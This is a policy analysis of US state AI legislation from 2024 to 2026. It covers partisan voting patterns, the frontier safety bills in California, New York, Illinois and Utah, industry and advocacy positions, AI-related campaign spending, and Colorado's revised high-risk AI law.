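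The result for Democratic control is also uncertain. The first model's 95% confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds of a law to odds almost a hundred times higher. The two main studies describe this result differently. Parinandi and colleagues treat it as some evidence that Democratic control leads to AI laws, while Jacobson and colleagues cite the same article for the view that party control does not appear to explain them. The result is based on only 27 laws and is significant only at p < 0.10, so it does not firmly support either reading.

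Later studies find a clearer party difference in how many bills states introduce. In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) used keywords to find AI bills from the 2023 and 2024 sessions in 43 states. She compared each state's total with party control and with legislative professionalism, a measure of members' pay, staff and time in session. Professional legislatures under Democratic control, such as those in California and New York, tended to have the most bills. Texas and Virginia were exceptions. Texas ranked 7th for AI bills but 24th for professionalism, and Virginia ranked 5th for bills but 33rd for professionalism. Democratic New Jersey ranked 13th for bills but 6th for professionalism.

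Her ranking cannot separate party from professionalism because Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional legislatures in her data and only two of the ten most professional. A keyword count also does not measure how legislators voted.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 385 bills that Brookings had tracked up to October 2025. A Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a young population was associated with many bills, as was a Democratic governor combined with high income per person. A Republican-leaning electorate was associated with few bills, as was an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor. The paper concludes that a state needs both the means and the political will to act.

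Dawson and colleagues examined 260 AI measures from 2025. Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84, and the other three, in Minnesota, New Jersey and Tennessee, were bipartisan. Democrats wrote most of the sweeping bills on developers and businesses, while both parties were interested in banning election deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

But the party difference nearly disappears when researchers count laws instead of bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 136 of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025, or 62%, came from states that Trump had won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62%, so both groups of states averaged about 4.4 laws per state. North Dakota was among the states that enacted the most, although Langehennig had found only one AI bill there for 2023 and 2024.

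The balance was similar in 2026. Brennen found that by 1 July, 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69% of states under full Democratic control. Laws California enacts after that date will widen the gap slightly.

Democratic-leaning states introduce many more AI bills, but Republican-leaning states pass about as many AI laws. Both findings can be true because a legislature may pass only a few of the bills it considers.

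### Agreement on which kinds of law?

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, examines 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. It argues that the states share the same concerns, contrary to the White House's claim that they are heading in fifty directions.

Many states have passed AI laws on the same subjects. Hayden counted 82 laws on deepfakes in 38 states, 85 on government use of AI and related study groups in 34 states, and 46 on education in 30 states, with some laws counted under more than one subject. Many of the laws fund programmes, set up committees or extend existing crimes to AI-generated images, none of which costs AI companies much.

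Only 33 of the 276 laws, or 12%, put specific duties on the developers of AI or the organisations that use it, and they came from just 12 states. A few of those states, including Texas and Utah, are Republican-led. Republicans and Democrats do agree on matters such as sexual deepfakes, but the other 38 states had passed no law that would show agreement on regulating AI companies.

Hayden treats the laws as evidence of what Americans want, but concedes that some interests have more lobbying power than others. This weakens the inference considerably. A state may leave companies alone because its voters prefer it or because the companies lobbied well, and one cannot tell which from a count of laws.

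### What the public wants

Nine in ten Americans support guardrails for AI, according to a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In the same poll, 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if they slowed AI progress.

These figures cover all respondents, but they are high enough to limit how far the parties can differ. If Republicans made up 30% of the people polled, and all of the 14% who did not favor mandatory standards were Republicans, then 16 of every 30 Republicans, a narrow majority, would still have favored them. The true Republican figure is almost certainly higher, since some Democrats and independents must have been among the 14%.

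Voters also seem to share legislators' respect for experts. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, 56% trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop the guardrails. Fathom has a stake in this result because it promotes independent checks on AI.

However, Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2025 review of public opinion by Dreksler and others as evidence that partisan differences over AI governance are growing. Both findings could be true, because people can agree that AI needs rules while disagreeing about who should write them and how strict they should be. Legislators showed much the same pattern in the 2021 survey.

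Observers also disagree about whether legislators from the two parties are drifting apart on AI. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation has narrowed as lobbying has become better organised and proposals stricter. But Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that legislators of both parties were coming together on AI and data centres in most states. It quoted David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, as saying that large technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". No published study seems to have extended the roll-call analysis past 2022, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

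### Would the same pattern hold for frontier bills?

None of the bills in the two main studies dealt with catastrophic risk from powerful models. In the Niskanen Center's 2025 podcast *Making AI policy*, Parinandi called his own study "already dated" and said that legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem and that states were not yet passing copies of each other's laws. That soon changed for frontier safety laws, when New York and Illinois adopted the definitions in California's SB 53.

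The four triggers suggest that a disclosure law for frontier models could attract Republicans. Catastrophic risk is a new issue that neither party has long been identified with, and legislators can address it without agreeing about race. Academics prepared the report that informed SB 53. California and Illinois also send incident reports to their emergency agencies, which makes their laws more like disaster planning than civil rights legislation.

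Other findings suggest more Republican resistance to frontier laws. These laws regulate private companies, whose views Republican legislators value highly. Frontier laws would also count as consumer protection under the rule Parinandi and colleagues used, because they aim to protect the public from misuse of AI. On consumer protection bills, the researchers found a 16-point gap between the parties, though most Republicans would still vote yes.

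Presenting a frontier bill as good for innovation would not necessarily close the party gap. The roll-call study found no significant party difference on bills that promoted the industry, but it sorted bills by what they did, so a safety bill described as pro-innovation would still count as a safety bill. Neither main study tested whether the same bill would win more votes under a different description.

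Any agreement on disclosure may also be temporary. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a mild law as a first step and Republicans accept it to head off a stricter one. Such an alliance would break when the next step came. California's December 2026 proposals would let officials halt a model's training or release. They are the kind of next step the researchers had in mind, but legislators have not yet voted on them. Among the enacted frontier laws, Illinois's SB 315 is the best test of this, because it requires a yearly audit as well as disclosure.

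## Who supported and opposed the frontier safety bills?

All four frontier bills passed by wide margins, but Republican support varied greatly. In Illinois, most Republicans in both chambers voted for SB 315. In California, Democrats had enough votes to pass SB 1047 and SB 53 on their own, and given the Senate totals, few Republicans there could have voted for either bill.

The companies were also divided. Anthropic went from conditional support in 2024 to asking for stricter rules in 2026. OpenAI and Meta came to accept mild state laws, while OpenAI's president and Meta put money into campaigns for lighter regulation.

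### The votes

| Bill | Chamber | Yes–no | Democratic seats | Fewest Republicans who can have voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | California Assembly | 49–15 | 62 | 0 |
| | California Senate | 29–9 | 31 | 0 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | New York Assembly | 119 yes | 103 | 16 |
| | New York Senate | 58–1 | 41 | 17 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | California Assembly | 59–7 | 60 | 0 |
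| | California Senate | 29–8 | 30 | 0 |
| SB 315, May 2026 | Illinois House | 110–0 | 78 | 32 |
| | Illinois Senate | 52–5 | 40 | 12 |

The last column is the minimum number of Republican yes votes, calculated as total yes votes minus Democratic seats. In the Illinois Senate, for example, 52 members voted yes and Democrats held 40 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted yes. The true number is higher if any Democrats were absent or voted no.

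The Illinois figures come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a copy of the bill's official history, and the SB 53 figures come from FastDemocracy, another bill-tracking site. The SB 1047 counts come from Senator Scott Wiener's announcements from the day of each vote, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* for the Assembly and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* for the Senate, so the final record may differ by a vote or two.

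SB 315 is bipartisan in all three senses, with sponsors from both parties, votes from the minority party, and support from a majority of each party in each chamber. Based on seat counts, at least 32 of the 40 Republicans in the Illinois House and at least 12 of the 19 in the Senate voted yes.

New York's RAISE Act had Democratic lead sponsors but won Republican votes in both chambers. At least 17 of the 22 Republican senators supported it, along with most Democrats. In the Assembly, at least 16 of the 47 Republicans must have voted for it, given the vote total, but it is unclear from that total whether a majority did. These votes were on the version that barred risky releases, before Governor Hochul had the bill rewritten.

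The California bills are harder to call bipartisan. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists two sponsors for SB 53, both Democrats. Senator Scott Wiener announced that the bill had passed "in a bipartisan vote", but if no Democratic senator voted no in September, at most two of the ten Republican senators can have voted yes. In the Assembly, Republicans held 20 seats but only seven members voted no, so many Republicans must have either supported the bill or not voted. In California, not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs a majority of all members.

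The SB 53 vote that looks most bipartisan was on an earlier version of the bill. California Legislature analysts list 37 senators, including all ten Republicans, as voting for it in May 2025, with nobody against. That version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster and had no disclosure requirements. Eight senators opposed the final version, and at least five of them had supported the earlier one, since only three senators did not vote in May. A California State Assembly analysis from September still gave the Senate vote as "37-0", which a reader could easily mistake for the vote on the final bill.

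SB 1047 had less support among Democrats than the later bills did. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that it "squeaked by" in the Assembly. It needed 41 votes and got 49, so at least a dozen Democrats did not vote for it. Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had spoken against the bill that month. A year later, SB 53 got 59 votes, although Democrats held two fewer seats. That total is high enough for nearly all Assembly Democrats to have voted for it.

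### Why Republicans in Illinois voted yes

SB 315 ended up with 91 sponsors. Eleven were Republicans, including the party's leaders in both chambers, Senator John Curran and Representative Tony McCombie. But only one Republican senator, Sue Rezin, had signed on before the Senate voted on 21 May. Seven other Republican senators, including Curran, added their names between 27 and 30 May, when the House was about to pass the bill or had already passed it. Their sponsorship is therefore better evidence that the bill was popular than that a bipartisan team wrote it.

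Republicans supported the Illinois bill early in committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) records a 13–0 vote for an amendment on 20 May, with Curran, Rezin and two other Republicans in favor. Rezin became a chief co-sponsor that day. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology site, reports that the sponsor negotiated amendments with Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency, and that these talks delayed the law's main duties to 2028. No stronger source confirms this account, but it fits the timing.

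The bill's content also made it easier to support. Representative Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, told WAND, a local television station, that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", so companies would have to do much of the work anyway. Democrats also hold large majorities in Illinois, so Republicans had little power to stop the bill and gave up little by voting for it. That makes the unanimous House vote less informative than it would be in a closely divided chamber. Still, Republicans could have abstained or opposed the bill in protest, and only five senators voted no.

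Three months before the Illinois vote, the White House condemned a similar bill in Utah. Its opposition had far more effect in Utah, which Republicans run, than in Illinois.

### Republican sponsors in Utah and Michigan

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. According to News From The States, Fiefia assured a committee that the bill would leave companies free to design their own models. He said they would only need to "tell us how you’re going to keep our kids safe", explain how they would keep the public safe, and report incidents.

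The argument worked in committee, where the bill won unanimous support, according to PYMNTS. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then sent a memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo offered no amendments or legal argument.

When the House debated the bill days later, Fiefia told members about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He argued that the company had rushed the product out without following its own safety protocols. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. It never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns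 and that legislators would keep studying the subject. He promised to go ahead with a separate bill on companion chatbots.

The memo very probably stopped HB 286. The bill had a Republican sponsor, a unanimous committee vote and a child-safety message, and nothing else known about its progress explains the sudden halt. A conservative commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended it as a measured bill that created no new agency or private right to sue. Republican legislators from several states also objected to the pressure on Utah in a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), but neither the commentary nor the letter revived the bill.

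In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner, also a Republican, introduced HB 4668 in 2025. It would require more than Utah's bill did, including checks by outside evaluators. Her party controls the Michigan House, but the bill was still pending when CSIS compared frontier frameworks in June 2026. No Republican-led legislature has yet passed a frontier safety law.

The outcomes in Utah and Illinois suggest that many Republicans will vote for a frontier safety bill when their national leaders don't make it a test of loyalty. Utah Republicans would have had to pass their bill over the White House's objection, while in Illinois the bill was going to pass however Republicans voted.

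### Advocates, unions, academics and business groups

The main advocates were small organisations that work on AI risk. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined them on SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project on SB 53. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed SB 1047.

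Child-protection groups brought the bills a larger base of public support. Common Sense Media supported SB 53, although the bill was about catastrophes and did little specifically for children. In Utah, the group Parents RISE! called HB 286 the "bare minimum" and criticised "unelected officials in D.C." for trying to defeat it.

Unions played a smaller part. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The union's members worry about digital copies of performers, which the bill did not cover, so its support was probably part of a wider fight with AI companies.

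Academics split over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, arguing that it would hurt university research and models whose weights anyone can download. Newsom then chose Li to help lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53, which gave SB 53 a source of expert support that SB 1047 had lacked. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a longtime advocate of regulation, said in a statement collected by Senator Scott Wiener that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Clark Barrett of the Stanford Center for AI Safety supported SB 53 more cautiously, as a step towards balancing progress and prudence.

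Some founders also backed SB 53. Steve Newman, who helped create the software that became Google Docs, called it a reasonable approach. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, said it would produce evidence for better policy. Wiener chose these endorsements for a press release, so they do not show how common support was among founders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator had campaigned against SB 1047. TechNet, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

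### How the developers changed position

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | Later state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | asked for amendments, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | endorsed SB 53; in 2026 called for more than transparency |
| OpenAI | opposed | asked for federal or European compliance to count in California; welcomed SB 53 and the RAISE Act once signed |
| Meta | opposed | called SB 53 a positive step; funded campaigns for state candidates who favor the industry |
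| Google | opposed | its trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless amended |

Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 if it were amended. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to have the bill punish companies for disasters they caused, instead of letting the state enforce detailed precautions before any harm occurred. After he made some of these changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was substantially improved and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it.

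Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. By July 2026 it wanted laws that went further. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, it said it had supported several state transparency laws but that, given the pace of progress, "transparency alone is insufficient".

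OpenAI preferred one national standard throughout, even as its public statements about state bills became more favourable. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier safety was a federal matter. A year later the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules. It also expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and again asked for federal legislation. OpenAI's position changed less between 2024 and 2025 than the state bills did, which lost their liability provisions and gained clauses that recognise federal standards.

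Meta warned that SB 1047 would discourage developers from releasing open models, because developers could be held liable for what other people did with them. SB 53 has no such liability, and Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. In the same month, Meta launched a political committee to fight state AI bills.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, was an exception among AI company owners. He said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047.

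### The campaign committees

The AI industry and its critics have used both super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also take part in politics but usually need not disclose its donors.

| Group | Known backers | Money | Aim |
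|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Joe Lonsdale | about $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | light rules, and a national law that overrides the states |
| Public First Action and three linked super PACs | Anthropic; most other donors undisclosed | said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million | stronger safeguards |
| Meta's two committees | Meta | $65 million by February 2026 | state candidates friendly to the industry |
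| Guardrails Alliance | union members, safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees | not given | opposing Leading the Future |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The two investors each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The donors gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and some people connected with OpenAI are on the other side. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026, advertises support from OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

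Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group not use the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The group can still spend Anthropic's money on policy advertising and save other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the condition. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the total came from other donors. The disclosed contributors to the network's super PACs include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

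Both networks support Republican and Democratic candidates. In Florida, for instance, Public First ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, and cited his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws.

Meta directs its money at the people who write state laws. In September 2025 it set up a national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates from both parties, as Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported. A second committee works only in California. Their combined funding is $65 million, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The other two networks' best-known contests were for Congress, which can override state laws but does not write them.

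### Alex Bores and the 2026 primaries

In the first primaries, in March, Leading the Future spent between $500,000 and $750,000 on each of three Republican House candidates in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won or were ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Public First had mixed results that night.

The largest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June. Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

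Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who led him 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

The industry's money may have decided such a close race, but there are other explanations. Bores's supporters in the AI fight outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Lasher also had the outgoing congressman's backing and $10 million from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Lasher, the winner, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted, and like Bores, he campaigned on AI safety.

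The campaign against Bores may have been meant to frighten other legislators. Bores warned that the attacks would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). That effect is hard to find in the states. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on 27 May, in the middle of the campaign, and California legislators introduced much stricter bills in December. However, legislators who decided not to introduce a bill would leave no trace.

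Neither side gained much from its spending in the primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related committees had spent over $50 million across 35 elections by late June, with nearly $28 million from supporters of regulation and $22 million from its opponents. Supporters therefore outspent opponents in this period, contrary to the common picture of a wealthy industry facing poorly funded safety advocates, although much of the advocates' money also came from the AI industry.

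### The general election

By November the AI committees had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the later spending went to races that were not close. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers attributed this low share to public anger over data centres and jobs.

Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most either network spent on a competitive general election. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

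These losses are weak evidence about AI regulation. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reported that voters were angrier about data centres than about frontier models. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This widely quoted tally combines the two industries, but cryptocurrency committees accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Cryptocurrency committees also suffered the most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race.

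The elections show that opposing AI regulation did not easily win votes, and that heavy spending could not reliably defeat candidates who supported regulation.

### Why would a company support its own regulation?

Companies may accept rules they already follow, which explains much of the change between 2024 and 2025. SB 53 required little that was new from leading developers, and opposition softened as the threat of liability disappeared. Anthropic fits this pattern especially well because it moved towards supporting SB 1047 as Wiener amended it, then endorsed the milder SB 53.

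Compliance costs alone don't explain Anthropic's position. It asked for rules beyond transparency, and it may have helped negotiate the Illinois bill, which requires audits. Compliance costs don't explain the campaign against Bores either. The final RAISE Act put few new burdens on OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor, has no duties under it. Leading the Future's donors seem to have been more worried about what other legislators would do next.

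Companies may also support frontier safety laws because the rules hurt their rivals. The laws are poorly suited to hurting startups, since the heavier duties fall only on companies with large revenues, but SB 53 could hurt a large rival that spends less on safety. Wiener's promise of a "level playing field" describes the same effect more favorably. SB 53 also benefits public safety, so the fact that it benefits Anthropic does not show that it is a bad law.

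A company might also support a mild law to head off a strict one. Meta's conduct fits this explanation best, since it praised SB 53 after fighting SB 1047 and funded candidates who would resist further bills. OpenAI's conduct fits in part. It sought ways for compliance with federal or European rules to replace state duties, while its president funded a campaign for a national law that would override state laws. Anthropic's conduct does not fit after July 2026, because it was then asking for stricter rules.

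Companies' existing practices therefore best explain why opposition weakened, and the wish to avoid stricter laws best explains why OpenAI's president and Meta kept spending. Anthropic may sincerely believe its warnings, or it may expect strict rules to burden it less than its competitors. Either motive would lead it to support the same bills, so its response to a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be a better test.

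### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public.

Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. SB 53 does exempt those companies from its heavier duties, and very few startups train frontier models at all, so the law is weak evidence for Sacks's charge. Sacks's argument is stronger against state AI laws as a whole, many of which cover small businesses, but Anthropic did not write most of those laws.

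Safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint, that the industry captured the process by weakening the rules. The drafting history supports their complaint better, since the late cuts to the California and New York bills helped every large developer, including those that opposed the bills.

Bores's primary opponents made a similar charge against him, arguing in a televised debate that his AI proposals would favor technology firms, according to Particle's *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary as Candidates Clash*, an automated news summary. Public First's $15 million made the accusation plausible, but Bores had introduced his bill before Public First existed, and it was stricter than the one New York enacted.

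Lawmakers can hardly write rules for frontier models without consulting the few companies that build them, so industry influence alone does not prove regulatory capture. The clauses the companies changed are better evidence. Large developers won substantial concessions, most of which loosened the requirements for everyone the laws covered.

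## How did broader AI laws fare in Colorado, Texas, Virginia and other states?

Most broad laws on high-risk AI either failed between 2024 and 2026 or survived only after legislators removed their main duties. Colorado enacted one in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, a veto threat stopped Connecticut's, and Texas passed its version only after dropping most of the duties on private companies. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also lost strict clauses, but all three remain law.

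### A shared draft

In summer 2023, Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, began leading a group of legislators from both parties and nearly thirty states. They wanted to learn about AI and avoid writing incompatible laws. The group, later known as the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, met seven times with help from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, according to Byte Back (2024), a privacy law blog.

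Maroney then coordinated his drafting with Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate. Maroney filed SB 2 in Connecticut in February 2024. Rodriguez filed SB 205 in Colorado on 10 April, and its text largely matched the Connecticut bill at that time.

Part of Colorado's bill may have come from business. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill basically originated in model legislation from a human resources technology company. Workday, one such company, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated the governor when he signed the bill.

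Rodriguez's first version also had a section on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. Byte Back reported that legislators removed it to narrow the bill and answer objections. After that, the bill dealt almost entirely with discrimination.

### What Colorado enacted in 2024

Colorado's law applied to any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), software that only assisted a decision could still be a substantial factor if its output could change the result.

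Developers of these systems and the businesses that used them, called deployers, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The definition covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. For example, a lender could have been liable if its software rejected 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% of equally qualified applicants from another, even if nobody there had intended or noticed the difference.

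A developer had to:

- give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing for bias;
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- tell the Attorney General and known deployers within 90 days if it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination.

A deployer had to:

- run a risk management programme;
- assess each system's impact every year, and again after a substantial change;
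- tell people before the system helped to make a decision about them;
- explain the main reasons for an unfavorable decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the Attorney General within 90 days.

A company that did all this would get a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme and the impact assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

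All nine sponsors of Colorado's bill were Democrats. The House passed it 41 to 22, with two Republicans in favor and six Democrats against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The Senate first passed it 23 to 11, then passed the House's amended version 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democrats held 23 Senate seats, so at least five Republicans supported the final text.

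### A signature with reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and immediately asked legislators to improve it. In a letter quoted by Pluribus News, he complained of a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in the state. He had told reporters he could accept the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time for changes.

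The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed". It also objected to the right of appeal, arguing that people could not tell whether discrimination had caused a decision and so could appeal any decision they disliked. Scherer, by contrast, complained that enforcement was weak and the small-business exemption too wide. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, testified against the bill, according to a hearing record from the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

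Less than a month after the signing, and twenty months before the law was due to take effect, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Rodriguez, promised to revise it. They proposed to cover fewer systems, shift the burden from small businesses to developers, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact.

### Two failed rewrites and a delay

Agreeing on the new text was much harder. In spring 2025 Rodriguez introduced a bill to narrow and postpone the law, but consumer advocates and business groups could not settle on its terms, and the bill failed. Some Democrats then tried to attach a delay to another bill, but Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law, blocked them with a filibuster.

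Polis called a special session that August. One proposal would have let rejected applicants request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the decision, and would have made developers and deployers jointly liable. Business associations opposed the liability clause. A rival bipartisan bill would have cut the compliance duties, but critics objected that it limited people's ability to sue.

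Legislators gave up on both rewrites. They cut everything from the first bill except a new starting date, 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The bill kept its title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems". The House passed the delay 48 to 14, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025), and the Senate passed it 29 to 3. The three senators listed as voting no in the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) were all Democrats.

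### The 2026 replacement

The governor then convened his own task force, which spent about six months on a new framework. Many of its recommendations went into SB 26-189, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Rodriguez introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

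The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and does not define algorithmic discrimination. Its main requirements concern documents, notices and a right to ask for human review.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against discrimination | yes | no |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | yes | no |
| Reports of discrimination to the Attorney General | within 90 days | no |
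| Developer's documentation for deployers | yes, including testing for bias | yes, but without bias testing |
| Notice before a decision | to each person, with details of the system | a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavorable decision | the principal reasons | a plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | if technically feasible | if commercially reasonable |
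| Exemption for small deployers | partial | none |
| Right to cure | a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days' notice, until 2030 |

A property company with 60 employees might reject a rental applicant after screening software gives her a low score. Under the 2024 law, the company would have had to check the software for bias every year and give her the main reasons for the rejection. Under the 2026 law, it does not have to check for bias. It can warn applicants with a prominent notice on its website, and it must tell her within 30 days what part the software played and how to request a human review. She can still sue for discrimination under civil rights law, and the 2026 law sets out how a court should divide the fault between the company and the software's developer.

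The votes changed along with the text. Colorado's Senate passed the 2026 bill 34 to 1 and its House passed it 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Given the number of Democratic seats, at least 11 of the 12 Republican senators and 14 of the 22 Republican representatives must have voted yes. Seven Republican senators also signed on as sponsors.

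Former opponents had also come to support SB26-189. The Colorado Technology Association testified in favor, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union and the state hospital association. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists nobody who testified against the bill.

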